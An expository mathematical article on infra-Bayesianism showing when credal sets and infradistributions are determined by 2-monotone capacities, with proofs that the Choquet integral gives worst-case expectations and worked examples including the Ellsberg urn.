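# Choquet capacities, belief functions and Choquet integrals as special credal sets in infra-Bayesianism

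## Credal sets, worst-case expectations and infradistributions

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions on the same outcomes. It represents the beliefs of someone who can rule out some distributions but has no grounds for weighting those that remain. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked with such sets for decades under the heading of imprecise probability. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision, in 2020. The theory builds its hypotheses from credal sets and from a generalisation of them, the infradistribution.

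Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, motivate the use of sets by considering an agent whose environment is more complex than any hypothesis the agent can compute, if only because the environment contains the agent. The agent cannot hope to learn the true distribution over its observations, but it may still learn a property of that distribution, such as that every other bit is a 0. The distributions with that property form a credal set.

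Some credal sets are completely determined by a capacity, which assigns one number to each event. These sets have far shorter descriptions than others, and finding the worst-case expectation over one takes little more than sorting the outcomes by value. The theory of capacities is much older than infra-Bayesianism, so it is useful to know which infradistributions have this form and how much of the older theory applies to them.

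### The Ellsberg urn

In an example from the economics site EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No probabilities r, b and y for the three colours fit both preferences, because the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and held that a simple decision rule describes it. How common the pattern is remains somewhat disputed. The encyclopedia cites experiments that find it robustly and others that find it less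 often than people assume.

The credal set for the urn is easy to write down. It contains every distribution of the form

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = t, P(yellow) = 2/3 − t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 2/3.

The uncertainty about t is Knightian because nothing in the description of the urn makes one value of t more probable than another. With 60 balls, t can take only 61 values, but the credal set also includes the distributions for the values in between. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes that a set of distributions and its convex hull give the same worst-case expectations, so the extra distributions do not change them.

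The lower expectation of a function f over a credal set K is the smallest expected value that any member of K gives it:

E̲(f) = min over P in K of E_P(f).

Every P in the set gives the bet on red an expectation of 100 × 1/3, so its lower expectation is about $33.33. The bet on black has a lower expectation of $0, reached at t = 0, when the urn has no black balls. The bet on "red or yellow" has a lower expectation of $33.33, reached at t = 2/3. The bet on "black or yellow" has an expectation of $66.67 for every t.

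Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Here the agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", the pattern that no single distribution could produce. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* derives the rule from axioms about preference. It mainly changes the classical axioms by weakening independence. A preference between two acts must stay the same only when both are mixed with the same constant act, which has the same outcome in every state. Given a further non-degeneracy condition, the preferences determine the convex set of distributions uniquely.

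The lower expectation of an event's indicator function, which is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, is the event's lower probability. In the urn, red has lower probability 1/3, black and yellow have 0 each, and "black or yellow" has 2/3, so lower probabilities need not be additive. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a guaranteed expectation of $0, but together they have one of $66.67, because their worst cases are at opposite ends of the credal set.

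Lower expectations were studied earlier under the name "coherent lower previsions". *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) cites Peter Walley's result that coherent lower previsions are exactly the lower expectations of sets of distributions, so each can be identified with a closed convex set of distributions.

### Adding a constant

The elements of an infradistribution are a-measures, which are slightly more general than probability distributions. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on the outcomes and b is a non-negative constant. Its value on a function f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. If we write m as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and λ ≥ 0 is the total mass of m, this value is λE_μ(f) + b. An ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0.

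The constant b is needed for updating because it stores the value of outcomes that an observation has ruled out. Diffractor and Vanessa motivate it with a fair coin and two candidate environments, with Knightian uncertainty between them. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent will say "tails" on tails. Before the toss, saying "tails" on heads as well has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5. Saying "heads" on heads has an expected reward of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is only 0.25. If the coin lands heads and the agent simply conditions each environment on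 this, either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". Conditioning has dropped the tails branch's contribution to the expected reward, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these two numbers as b, and keeps the mass λ = 1/2 on the heads branch, the worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads".

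### Two forms of one definition

On a finite set of outcomes, an infradistribution is a closed convex set H of a-measures that meets three further conditions. First, the masses λ have an upper bound. Second, if H contains (m, b), it also contains (m, b′) for every b′ > b. These additional pairs never affect a minimum, and including them gives each belief a single standard form. Third, H is normalised, meaning that the smallest b in H is 0 and the smallest λ + b is 1. Infinite outcome spaces also need a compactness condition, which requires all the measures in H to have nearly all their mass inside a common compact region.

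The second form is a functional h, a rule that takes a function f and returns a number:

h(f) = min over (m, b) in H of m(f) + b.

Such an h is monotone, so raising f anywhere never lowers h(f). It is also concave, meaning that h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(f′) for every p between 0 and 1. Normalisation becomes h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant functions. The bound on λ limits how fast h can change as f changes.

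The two forms are equivalent, because any h with these properties determines H as the set of all a-measures (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. This follows from Legendre–Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function by the affine functions lying above it. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which h is linear, and infra-Bayesianism extends probability theory by allowing h to be concave.

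### Five special kinds

Only the minimal points of H matter when taking a minimum over H. These are the pairs (m, b) in H whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. Conditions on the λ and b of the minimal points correspond to simple identities for h. The examples below use two outcomes, x and y.

| Kind | Identity for h | Minimal points | Example: h(f) = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 | min(f(x), 2f(y)) |
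| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 | min(f(x), ½f(y) + ½) |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every constant c | λ = 1 | min(f(x), f(y) + ½) |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every constant c and a ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 | min(f(x), ½f(x) + ½f(y)) |
| Sharp | h(f) = the minimum of f over a fixed compact set C | every distribution on C, with b = 0 | min(f(x), f(y)) |

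A homogeneous infradistribution is a set of measures without constants, though the measures may have total mass above 1. In the cohomogeneous case, one can read λ as the probability that the game starts. If it doesn't start, the agent receives a payoff of 1. A C-additive infradistribution can include constants, which act as guaranteed bonuses, but every measure in it must be a probability distribution.

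Crisp infradistributions are just credal sets, and the Ellsberg urn is an example. Any two of the first three properties imply crispness, since any two of the equations b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third. The crisp identity is close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's weakened independence axiom. If h is crisp, then h(pf + (1 − p)c) = p·h(f) + (1 − p)c, so mixing two acts with the same constant cannot reverse their order.

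A sharp infradistribution is a crisp one that specifies only that the outcome lies in a set C. "The ball is black or yellow" is an example, if we know nothing about the numbers of black and yellow balls. The infradistribution for the urn is not sharp, because it fixes the probability of red at 1/3.

### Which functions h accepts

The first infra-Bayesian posts defined h only for functions with values between 0 and 1, the natural range for a bounded utility. Later work let f be any bounded function (continuous, if the outcome space is infinite). This changes what some of the definitions mean. On all bounded functions, C-additivity is equivalent to the condition that h(c) = c for every constant c. On functions with values between 0 and 1, that condition is weaker than C-additivity. The homogeneous example h(f) = min(f(x), 2f(y)) satisfies it there but is not C-additive. If f is ½ at x and 0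 at y, then h(f) = 0, but adding ½ to f raises the value to 1 instead of ½. On all bounded functions, this h also fails the condition on constants, since h(−1) = −2.

Two functionals can also agree on functions with values between 0 and 1 and differ on other functions. With a single outcome x, the functionals f(x) and min(f(x), 2f(x)) are equal when f(x) ≥ 0, but at f(x) = −1 they give −1 and −2. The first is crisp on any range, while the second is crisp on functions with values between 0 and 1 but only homogeneous on all bounded functions.

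Updating produces this situation. An infra-Bayesian update uses a function g to assign values to the outcomes that the observation ruled out, then rescales the result so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 again. If the probability of x runs from 1/4 to 1/2 in the original credal set, observing x with g = 0 gives the updated functional min(f(x), 2f(x)), so whether the update preserves crispness depends on which functions f are allowed. Allowing all bounded functions also lets g take values outside [0, 1]. Below, h acts on all bounded functions unless the text restricts it to functions with values in [0, 1].

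### Old names and new ones

A note at the top of the 2020 introduction to the posts that introduced these notions says that the sequence "uses obsolete notation" but contains some results not covered elsewhere. It recommends that beginners read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. Gelb's sequence first develops the theory of learning for credal sets and reaches more general objects only in its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*.

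That part uses losses and maxima, whereas the older posts use utilities and minima. Its basic object is a contribution, a measure θ with total mass at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that contains the zero measure and every contribution smaller than one of its members. For a loss function L with values between 0 and 1, the expected loss of a supracontribution is the largest value of θ(L) over all θ in the set.

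To connect this to the table above, let f = 1 − L and pair each θ with the constant b = 1 − θ(X), where θ(X) is the total mass of θ. Then θ(f) + b = 1 − θ(L), so minimising θ(f) + b is the same as maximising the loss θ(L). A supracontribution that contains at least one full probability distribution is therefore a cohomogeneous infradistribution on [0, 1]-valued functions, written in terms of losses. The older notation is easier to compare with capacities because lower probabilities are also minima.

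The term "belief function" has two meanings. In the older infra-Bayesian posts, Diffractor and Vanessa use it for a map from an agent's policy to the set of distributions over histories that the policy might lead to. In Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory, a belief function is a special kind of capacity, a function of events that doesn't involve policies. The newer infra-Bayesian posts call the map from policies a "law", so from here on "belief function" has only Dempster and Shafer's meaning.

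### Why a short description matters

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of extreme minimal points, much as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners. In one experiment, it chooses between two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out lie in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. The worst case is the corner (0.3, 0.4), so the agent pulls the second arm and gets an average of at least 0.4.

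Two intervals make a rectangle with four corners, which are easy to list, but k intervals make a box with 2^k corners. For 20 arms, that is more than a million corners, even though 40 numbers describe the box completely. An agent that knew the set was a box could compute the worst case from the lower ends of the intervals without listing any corners. Aryal and colleagues restrict their agent to small hypothesis spaces and leave larger ones as an open problem.

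A general credal set has no such shortcut. The distributions on three outcomes form a triangle, and a convex polygon inside that triangle can have any number of corners. Each corner is the unique worst case for some function f, so leaving one out changes some lower expectation. With n outcomes, the polygon is replaced by a convex polytope in n − 1 dimensions. There may be no way to describe it that is much shorter than listing its corners or faces, and no quick way to find the worst corner for a given f.

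Summarising a credal set by its lower probabilities generally loses information. For three outcomes, the summary consists of only six numbers, excluding those for the empty event and the certain one. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* states that lower expectations determine lower probabilities, but not vice versa, and that lower expectations also essentially determine the set itself.

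A small example shows how large the loss can be. Let K₁ be the triangle with corners (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and let K₂ be the hexagon whose corners are all six orderings of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In both sets, every single outcome has lower probability 0 and every pair of outcomes has lower probability 1/3. But the function f with values 0, 2 and 1 on the three outcomes has lower expectation 2/3 over K₁ and 1/3 over K₂, where the minimum is at the corner (2/3, 0, 1/3), which is not in K₁. The hexagon contains every distribution compatible with the six lower probabilities, so they describe it completely, but they don't fully describe the triangle. An agent that started with the triangle and stored only these six numbers would act as if its credal set were the hexagon.

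## Capacities and the Choquet integral

A credal set is the core of a capacity if it contains every distribution compatible with its lower probabilities, as the hexagon does. If the capacity also satisfies a certain inequality for every pair of events, you can find a function's lower expectation by sorting its values and taking one weighted sum, without checking the credal set's corners.

### Capacities and their cores

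A capacity on a finite set X of outcomes assigns a number ν(A) to every event A. It gives 0 to the empty event and 1 to X, and ν(A) ≤ ν(B) whenever A ⊆ B. As Destercke and Dubois explain in *Special Cases* (2014), the last condition means that if A implies B, one cannot have more confidence in A than in B. Every probability distribution is a capacity, but a capacity need not be additive.

The core of ν is the credal set of all distributions P with P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Since P(A) = 1 − P(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is the complement of A, a lower bound on Aᶜ is also an upper bound on A. These upper bounds form another capacity, the dual of ν:

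ν̄(A) = 1 − ν(Aᶜ).

Every P in the core satisfies ν(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ ν̄(A).

Suppose an experiment has three outcomes, a, b and c, and we know only that none has probability above 1/2. A single outcome may have probability 0, but a pair has probability at least 1/2, because the remaining outcome has at most 1/2. So ν is 0 on single outcomes, 1/2 on pairs and 1 on the whole set, while ν̄ is 1/2 on single outcomes and 1 on pairs.

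Destercke and Dubois give a general formula for the lower probability when a credal set is defined by lower and upper bounds on the probability of each outcome. The lower probability of A is the larger of two numbers, the sum of the lower bounds inside A and 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds outside A. For {b, c} the two numbers are 0 and 1/2, and for {c} they are both 0, which agrees with the values above.

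Some capacities have an empty core, and others are lower on some events than the lower probability over their core. If ν is still 0 on single outcomes but q instead of 1/2 on pairs, the core contains the distributions in which no outcome has a probability above 1 − q. At q = 0.7 the core is empty, since three probabilities of at most 0.3 cannot add up to 1. At q = 0.6 the core is not empty, but every distribution in it gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.2, because the other two have at most 0.4 each. The capacity's value of 0 for single outcomes is therefore below their lower probability over the core.

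### 2-monotone capacities

A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

With A = {a, b} and B = {b, c}, this becomes 1 + 0 ≥ 2q, so q can be at most 1/2. No other pair of events gives a stricter condition. The example with q = 1/2 is therefore 2-monotone, with equality for this pair. It is not a belief function, which must also satisfy similar inequalities for three or more events.

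When A and B are disjoint, the condition becomes ν(A∪B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), which is called superadditivity. Superadditivity alone is too weak to be useful here, because the capacity with q = 0.7 is superadditive but has an empty core.

The dual of a 2-monotone capacity satisfies the reverse inequality,

ν̄(A∪B) + ν̄(A∩B) ≤ ν̄(A) + ν̄(B),

because taking complements turns unions into intersections. Such a capacity is 2-alternating. This was the form that Choquet studied first in *Theory of capacities* (1954), a work that began with a question about electrostatics. The Newtonian capacity of a body measures how much charge it holds at a given potential, and Choquet showed that it satisfies this inequality, which he named strong sub-additivity. He then used duals to carry results about alternating capacities over to monotone ones.

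There is another way to write 2-monotonicity, which makes the main proof easier. Let S ⊆ T, and let x be an outcome outside T. Setting A = S∪{x} and B = T in the definition gives

ν(T∪{x}) − ν(T) ≥ ν(S∪{x}) − ν(S).

In words, an outcome adds at least as much to an event as to any subset of it. In the example, c adds 0 to the empty event, 1/2 to {b} and 1/2 to {a, b}. Oyama (2023) proves in *Cores of Convex Games* that this condition on increments is equivalent to 2-monotonicity.

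### The Choquet integral

The expected value of a non-negative function f is the area under the curve that gives the probability of f ≥ t for each t. Choquet's integral replaces the probability with a capacity:

C_ν(f) = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ t) dt.

The event f ≥ t is an upper level set of f, and it shrinks as t grows. If f can be negative, one starts from its minimum instead of 0. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda, in *n-Monotone lower previsions*, use the formula

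C_ν(f) = min f + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from min f to max f,

where the infimum and supremum replace min f and max f if f does not attain them. This version covers all bounded functions.

Take f = (0, 1, 2), meaning that f is 0 at a, 1 at b and 2 at c. For t between 0 and 1 the upper level set is {b, c}, which has capacity 1/2. For t between 1 and 2 it is {c}, which has capacity 0. The integral is 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

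On a finite set the integral is always a sum. Sort the n outcomes so that f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) ≥ … ≥ f(xₙ), and let Aᵢ = {x₁, …, xᵢ} be the set of the first i outcomes, with A₀ empty. Between two neighbouring values of f the level set doesn't change, so

C_ν(f) = f(xₙ) + Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁)] ν(Aᵢ), for i from 1 to n − 1.

Call this the level-set formula. Collecting the terms that contain each f(xᵢ) gives the increment formula,

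C_ν(f) = Σ f(xᵢ) [ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁)], for i from 1 to n.

If two outcomes have the same value, their order does not affect the result, because the difference between their values in the level-set formula is 0.

In the example the sorted order is c, b, a, and ν is 0 on {c}, 1/2 on {b, c} and 1 on {a, b, c}. The increments are therefore 0 for c, 1/2 for b and 1/2 for a, so the integral is 2×0 + 1×½ + 0×½ = 1/2, as before. The calculation uses ν only at n nested events, although ν has a value for each of the 2ⁿ events.

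The increments are non-negative and add up to 1, so the Choquet integral is the expected value of f under a probability distribution that depends on how f ranks the outcomes.

### Comonotone functions

Two functions f and g are comonotone if they never rank two outcomes in opposite orders. That is, f(x) < f(y) and g(x) > g(y) never both hold. Sorting by f + g then puts both functions in descending order. The increment formula uses the same weights for f, g and f + g, so

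C_ν(f + g) = C_ν(f) + C_ν(g).

This property is comonotone additivity, and it holds for every capacity, whether 2-monotone or not.

The equation can fail for functions that are not comonotone. Let g = (2, 1, 0), the reverse of f = (0, 1, 2). By symmetry, the integral of g is also 1/2. But f + g equals 2 everywhere, so its integral is 2, while the separate integrals add up to 1. The two functions hedge each other, as the bets on black and yellow did in the Ellsberg urn. Comonotone functions can't hedge each other, because neither is high where the other is low.

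A constant is comonotone with every function, so C_ν(f + c) = C_ν(f) + c. Multiplying f by some a ≥ 0 keeps the sorted order and multiplies the integral by a. Hence every Choquet integral satisfies the identity for crisp infradistributions, h(c + af) = c + ah(f). It is also monotone, because raising f can only enlarge its upper level sets. An infradistribution must also be concave, and the Choquet integral is concave only if ν is 2-monotone.

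### Why sorting finds the worst case

The central theorem states that if ν is a 2-monotone capacity on a finite set, then for every function f

C_ν(f) = min over P in the core of E_P(f).

The proof shows that every distribution in the core gives f an expected value at least as large as the Choquet integral, and then constructs a distribution in the core for which the two are equal.

For the first part, take any P in the core and sort the outcomes by f. A distribution is itself a capacity, so replacing ν with P in the level-set formula gives E_P(f). The differences f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁) are never negative, and P(Aᵢ) ≥ ν(Aᵢ) because P is in the core. Therefore E_P(f) ≥ C_ν(f). This inequality holds even without 2-monotonicity.

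The distribution to construct is the one in the increment formula. Let

P*(xᵢ) = ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁).

Its expected value for f is C_ν(f). What remains is to show that P* belongs to the core, and for this 2-monotonicity is essential.

Take any event S and list its members in the sorted order as y₁, …, yₘ. Let Sₖ = {y₁, …, yₖ}, and let Bₖ be the set of all outcomes that come before yₖ in the full order, whether or not they belong to S. By construction P* gives yₖ the increment ν(Bₖ∪{yₖ}) − ν(Bₖ). The set Sₖ₋₁ is part of Bₖ, and an outcome adds at least as much to the larger event, so

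P*(yₖ) ≥ ν(Sₖ₋₁∪{yₖ}) − ν(Sₖ₋₁) = ν(Sₖ) − ν(Sₖ₋₁).

Adding these inequalities for all k gives P*(S) on the left and ν(S) − ν(∅) = ν(S) on the right, because the intermediate terms cancel. Hence P*(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S, so P* is in the core and attains the minimum. Oyama uses the same argument about increments to show that the core of a 2-monotone capacity is never empty.

In the example, sorting gave P* = (1/2, 1/2, 0) for f = (0, 1, 2). Direct minimisation agrees. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

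E_P(f) = P(b) + 2P(c) = 1 − P(a) + P(c).

No distribution in the core has P(a) above 1/2 or P(c) below 0, so the expected value is at least 1/2, and (1/2, 1/2, 0) attains this bound.

The capacity with q = 0.6 shows that, without 2-monotonicity, the Choquet integral can be lower than the minimum expectation over the core. Sorting gives b the increment 0.6, but no distribution in the core gives any outcome more than 0.4, so P* lies outside the core. The Choquet integral of f is 0.6, while the minimum expectation of f over the core is 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, attained at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The integral is still a valid lower bound.

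The Choquet integral of the indicator function of an event A is ν(A), so the theorem implies that a 2-monotone capacity is the lower probability of its core. The theorem also gives upper expectations. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016), in *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, state that integrating f against ν gives the minimum expectation of f over the core, and integrating f against ν̄ gives the maximum. In the example, ν̄ is 1 on {b, c} and 1/2 on {c}, so the upper expectation of f is 3/2.

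### The corners of the core

The construction of P* uses f only to order the outcomes. One can instead take any order, add the outcomes to a set one at a time, and assign to each the amount by which it increases ν. The n outcomes have n! orders, and if ν is 2-monotone, the resulting distributions are exactly the vertices of the core.

The first half of the proof shows that each such distribution is a corner. It gives every event Aᵢ in its chain the smallest probability allowed, ν(Aᵢ). If it were the average of two other distributions in the core, both would also give ν(Aᵢ) to every Aᵢ. But these n probabilities determine the probability of each outcome, so the two distributions would be the same.

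The other half follows from the theorem. On a finite set the core is a polytope, and every corner of a polytope is the unique minimizer of some linear function. So for each corner there is a function f whose expected value is lower at that corner than anywhere else in the core. Sorting by this f produces a distribution in the core with the same expected value, so that distribution must be the corner.

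In the example, the first outcome in the order receives 0 and the other two receive 1/2 each. The corners are

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Each corner comes from two of the six orders. For q = 1/3, the core is the hexagon discussed earlier. The increments are then 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so all six orders give different corners. The hexagon's lower expectation for a function with values 0, 2 and 1 was 1/3, and sorting the values gives the same result: 2×0 + 1×1/3 + 0×2/3 = 1/3.

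This description of the corners comes from game theory. Shapley studied games in which any group of players can earn some amount by cooperating, first in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) and then in the journal version, "Cores of Convex Games" (1971). Players correspond to outcomes, groups to events, and a group's earnings to the value of ν on that event. The core is the set of ways to divide the total that give every group at least what it could earn alone. A game is convex if ν is 2-monotone, which means that a player adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. If the players in a convex game arrive one at a time and each receives what they add, the resulting division is a corner of the core.

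Averaging these divisions over all n! orders gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint profit. For a convex game it lies in the core, because it is an average of the core's corners. In the three-outcome example it is the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The Shapley value is one way to choose a single distribution to represent the core, though the worst-case rule does not use it.

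### Concavity requires 2-monotonicity

The theorem implies that C_ν is concave whenever ν is 2-monotone, since a minimum of linear functions is concave. The converse also holds.

Choquet proved this with a short calculation, which he wrote out for alternating capacities. For monotone ones it goes as follows. Let 1_A and 1_B be the indicator functions of two events. Their sum is 2 on A∩B, 1 on the rest of A∪B and 0 elsewhere. Its upper level sets are A∪B for t between 0 and 1 and A∩B for t between 1 and 2, so

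C_ν(1_A + 1_B) = ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B).

If C_ν is concave, then C_ν(f + g) ≥ C_ν(f) + C_ν(g) for all f and g, because multiplying a function by 2 doubles its integral. Taking f and g to be the indicator functions of A and B gives ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), which is 2-monotonicity.

The capacity with q = 0.6 fails this condition and doesn't match the lower probabilities of its core, but simple examples on four outcomes show that a capacity can match them and still fail. This can't happen on three outcomes. De Cooman and colleagues cite Peter Walley's result that the lower probabilities of a credal set on three outcomes are always 2-monotone.

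Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, but we know nothing about how the results are related. Let t be the probability of two heads. Then two tails also has probability t, and each mixed result has probability 1/2 − t, where t can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Let A be the event that the first coin lands heads and B the event that the second does. Both have probability 1/2 whatever t is. A∩B has probability t, so its lower probability is 0, at t = 0. A∪B has probability 1 − t, so its lower probability is 1/2, at t = 1/2. The inequality would require 1/2 + 0 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2, which is false.

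The expected number of heads is 1 for every distribution in this credal set, but the Choquet integral of the number of heads is ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) = 1/2. The sorting method gives this wrong answer even though the lower probabilities lose no information about the credal set. They require both coins to be fair, so their core is exactly the credal set we started with.

The Choquet integral can also fail when the lower probabilities are 2-monotone but the credal set is smaller than their core, like the triangle inside the hexagon. It then gives the lower expectation over the hexagon, which can be too low for the triangle. The Choquet integral gives the right lower expectation for every function only if the lower probabilities are 2-monotone and the credal set is their whole core.

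### One worst case for a chain of events

2-monotonicity lets nested events share a single worst-case distribution, whereas in general different events may reach their lower probabilities at different distributions. On a finite set, a lower probability ν is 2-monotone if and only if, for every chain of events E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Eₘ, some distribution P in the core satisfies P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) for all i. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) state this result in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* and credit Chateauneuf and Jaffray (1989) with a proof. On infinite sets, the result also requires a compactness condition.

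The proof about sorting already establishes one direction. If we order the outcomes with the members of E₁ first, then the remaining members of E₂, and so on, the distribution built from this order gives every event in the chain its lower probability.

For the other direction, take any events A and B. The events A∩B and A∪B form a chain, so some P in the core gives both of them their lower probabilities. Then

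ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) = P(A∪B) + P(A∩B) = P(A) + P(B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B).

In the two-coin example, A∩B reaches its lower probability only at t = 0 and A∪B only at t = 1/2, so no single distribution is the worst case for both. In the example with three outcomes, the distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives both {c} and {b, c} their lower probabilities, which are 0 and 1/2 respectively.

The result also gives the inequality a meaning that is hard to see in the definition. Augustin and Schollmeyer write that 2-monotonicity "seems artificial" from the standpoint of the general theory of imprecise probability. They find no natural interpretation of it in the approach based on betting behaviour, and they defend it for its usefulness in statistics. The chain property at least explains why the Choquet integral works. The expected value of f depends only on the probabilities of its upper level sets, which form a chain,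 and a single distribution makes all of these probabilities as small as possible.

### The same theorem in other fields

Choquet's own proof that 2-monotonicity implies concavity didn't construct a distribution. The upper level sets of the pointwise maximum of f and g are unions of the level sets of f and g, and those of the pointwise minimum are intersections. Integrating the inequality for ν over t therefore gives

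C_ν(max(f, g)) + C_ν(min(f, g)) ≥ C_ν(f) + C_ν(g).

Choquet then considered any function on n-dimensional space that satisfies this inequality and doubles when its argument doubles. If the function is smooth, the inequality makes its mixed second derivatives non-negative, and the scaling property then makes the function concave. His general argument starts from this smooth case. The later proof by sorting is more useful for calculation because it also gives the worst distribution.

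In combinatorial optimisation, assigning increments in sorted order is the greedy algorithm for polymatroids. A polymatroid is the set of non-negative vectors whose coordinates over each subset S add up to at most F(S), where F is submodular, meaning it satisfies the 2-monotone inequality in reverse. Edmonds, in *Convex Extensions of Set Functions*, describes how the greedy algorithm gives a formula for the maximum of a linear function over this set, and how the formula extends F to a convex function of vectors. Because the inequality is reversed, maxima and convex functions replace the minima and concave functions used here.

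De Cooman and colleagues rely on Delbaen's *Convex games and extreme points* (1974) for the result that a 2-monotone capacity is the lower probability of its core even when there are infinitely many outcomes, and on Walley for the corresponding result about the Choquet integral. On an infinite set, the core may contain probabilities that are only finitely additive. Infradistributions consist of ordinary measures, which are countably additive, so applying the theorem to them on infinite spaces also requires ν to satisfy suitable continuity conditions.

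*Submodular functions and convexity* (Lovász, 1983) is the standard account in optimisation of the link between submodularity and convexity. Computer scientists now call the Choquet integral of a set function its Lovász extension. The extension is convex exactly when the set function is submodular, which is Choquet's equivalence with the signs reversed.

Schmeidler brought the Choquet integral into decision theory. His *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) shows that comonotone additivity characterises Choquet integrals. If a functional I is monotone and comonotone additive, and I(1) = 1, then it is the Choquet integral for the capacity ν(A) = I(1_A). To see this on a finite set, write f as a constant plus a weighted sum of the indicator functions of A₁, A₂ and so on. These events are nested, so their indicator functions are comonotone and I can be applied to each term separately.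 Comonotone additivity and monotonicity together allow the non-negative weights to come outside I, which gives the level-set formula.

In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), Schmeidler used this to build a theory of choice that allows the preferences in the Ellsberg urn. An agent ranks acts by their Choquet integrals. The main axiom, comonotonic independence, requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with a third act, if the three acts are pairwise comonotone. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin theory requires this only if the third act is constant.

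Neither theory contains the other. Schmeidler's theory allows capacities that are not 2-monotone. An agent who used ν̄ from the three-outcome example would value f = (0, 1, 2) at 3/2, the highest expected value of f over the core, and no maximin agent whose credal set is that core would value f at 3/2. The maximin theory allows credal sets whose lower expectation is not a Choquet integral, such as the one for the two coins. The preferences that fit both theories are those of a maximin agent whose credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity.

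## Which infradistributions are Choquet integrals

The Choquet integral of a capacity isn't always concave, so it isn't always an infradistribution, and some infradistributions, including crisp ones, are not Choquet integrals. On a finite set of outcomes, two statements describe exactly which functionals are both.

The Choquet integral of a capacity ν is an infradistribution if and only if ν is 2-monotone. In that case, the infradistribution is crisp and its credal set is the core of ν.

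An infradistribution h is a Choquet integral if and only if it is comonotone additive, meaning that h(f + g) = h(f) + h(g) whenever f and g are comonotone. The capacity is then ν(A) = h(1_A), and it is 2-monotone.

### Proof of the equivalence

For the first statement, we already know that every Choquet integral C_ν is monotone and satisfies the crisp identity, so C_ν(0) = 0 and C_ν(1) = 1. We also know that C_ν is concave exactly when ν is 2-monotone. The only other requirement is Lipschitz continuity. If f and g differ by at most d everywhere, then f ≤ g + d, so C_ν(f) ≤ C_ν(g) + d. The same holds with f and g exchanged, so C_ν(f) and C_ν(g) differ by at most d.

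When ν is 2-monotone, C_ν is also the lower expectation over the core of ν. A crisp infradistribution has only one credal set, so the credal set of C_ν is the core.

One direction of the second statement holds because every Choquet integral is comonotone additive. For the other direction, suppose h is a comonotone additive infradistribution. It is monotone and h(1) = 1, so by Schmeidler's theorem it is the Choquet integral for ν(A) = h(1_A), and ν is 2-monotone by the first statement. Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* assumes continuity under uniform convergence instead of monotonicity, but h is also continuous in this sense because the bound on λ limits how fast it can change.

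Comonotone additivity implies that h is crisp, because every function is comonotone with itself and with every constant. This argument therefore does not need to assume crispness.

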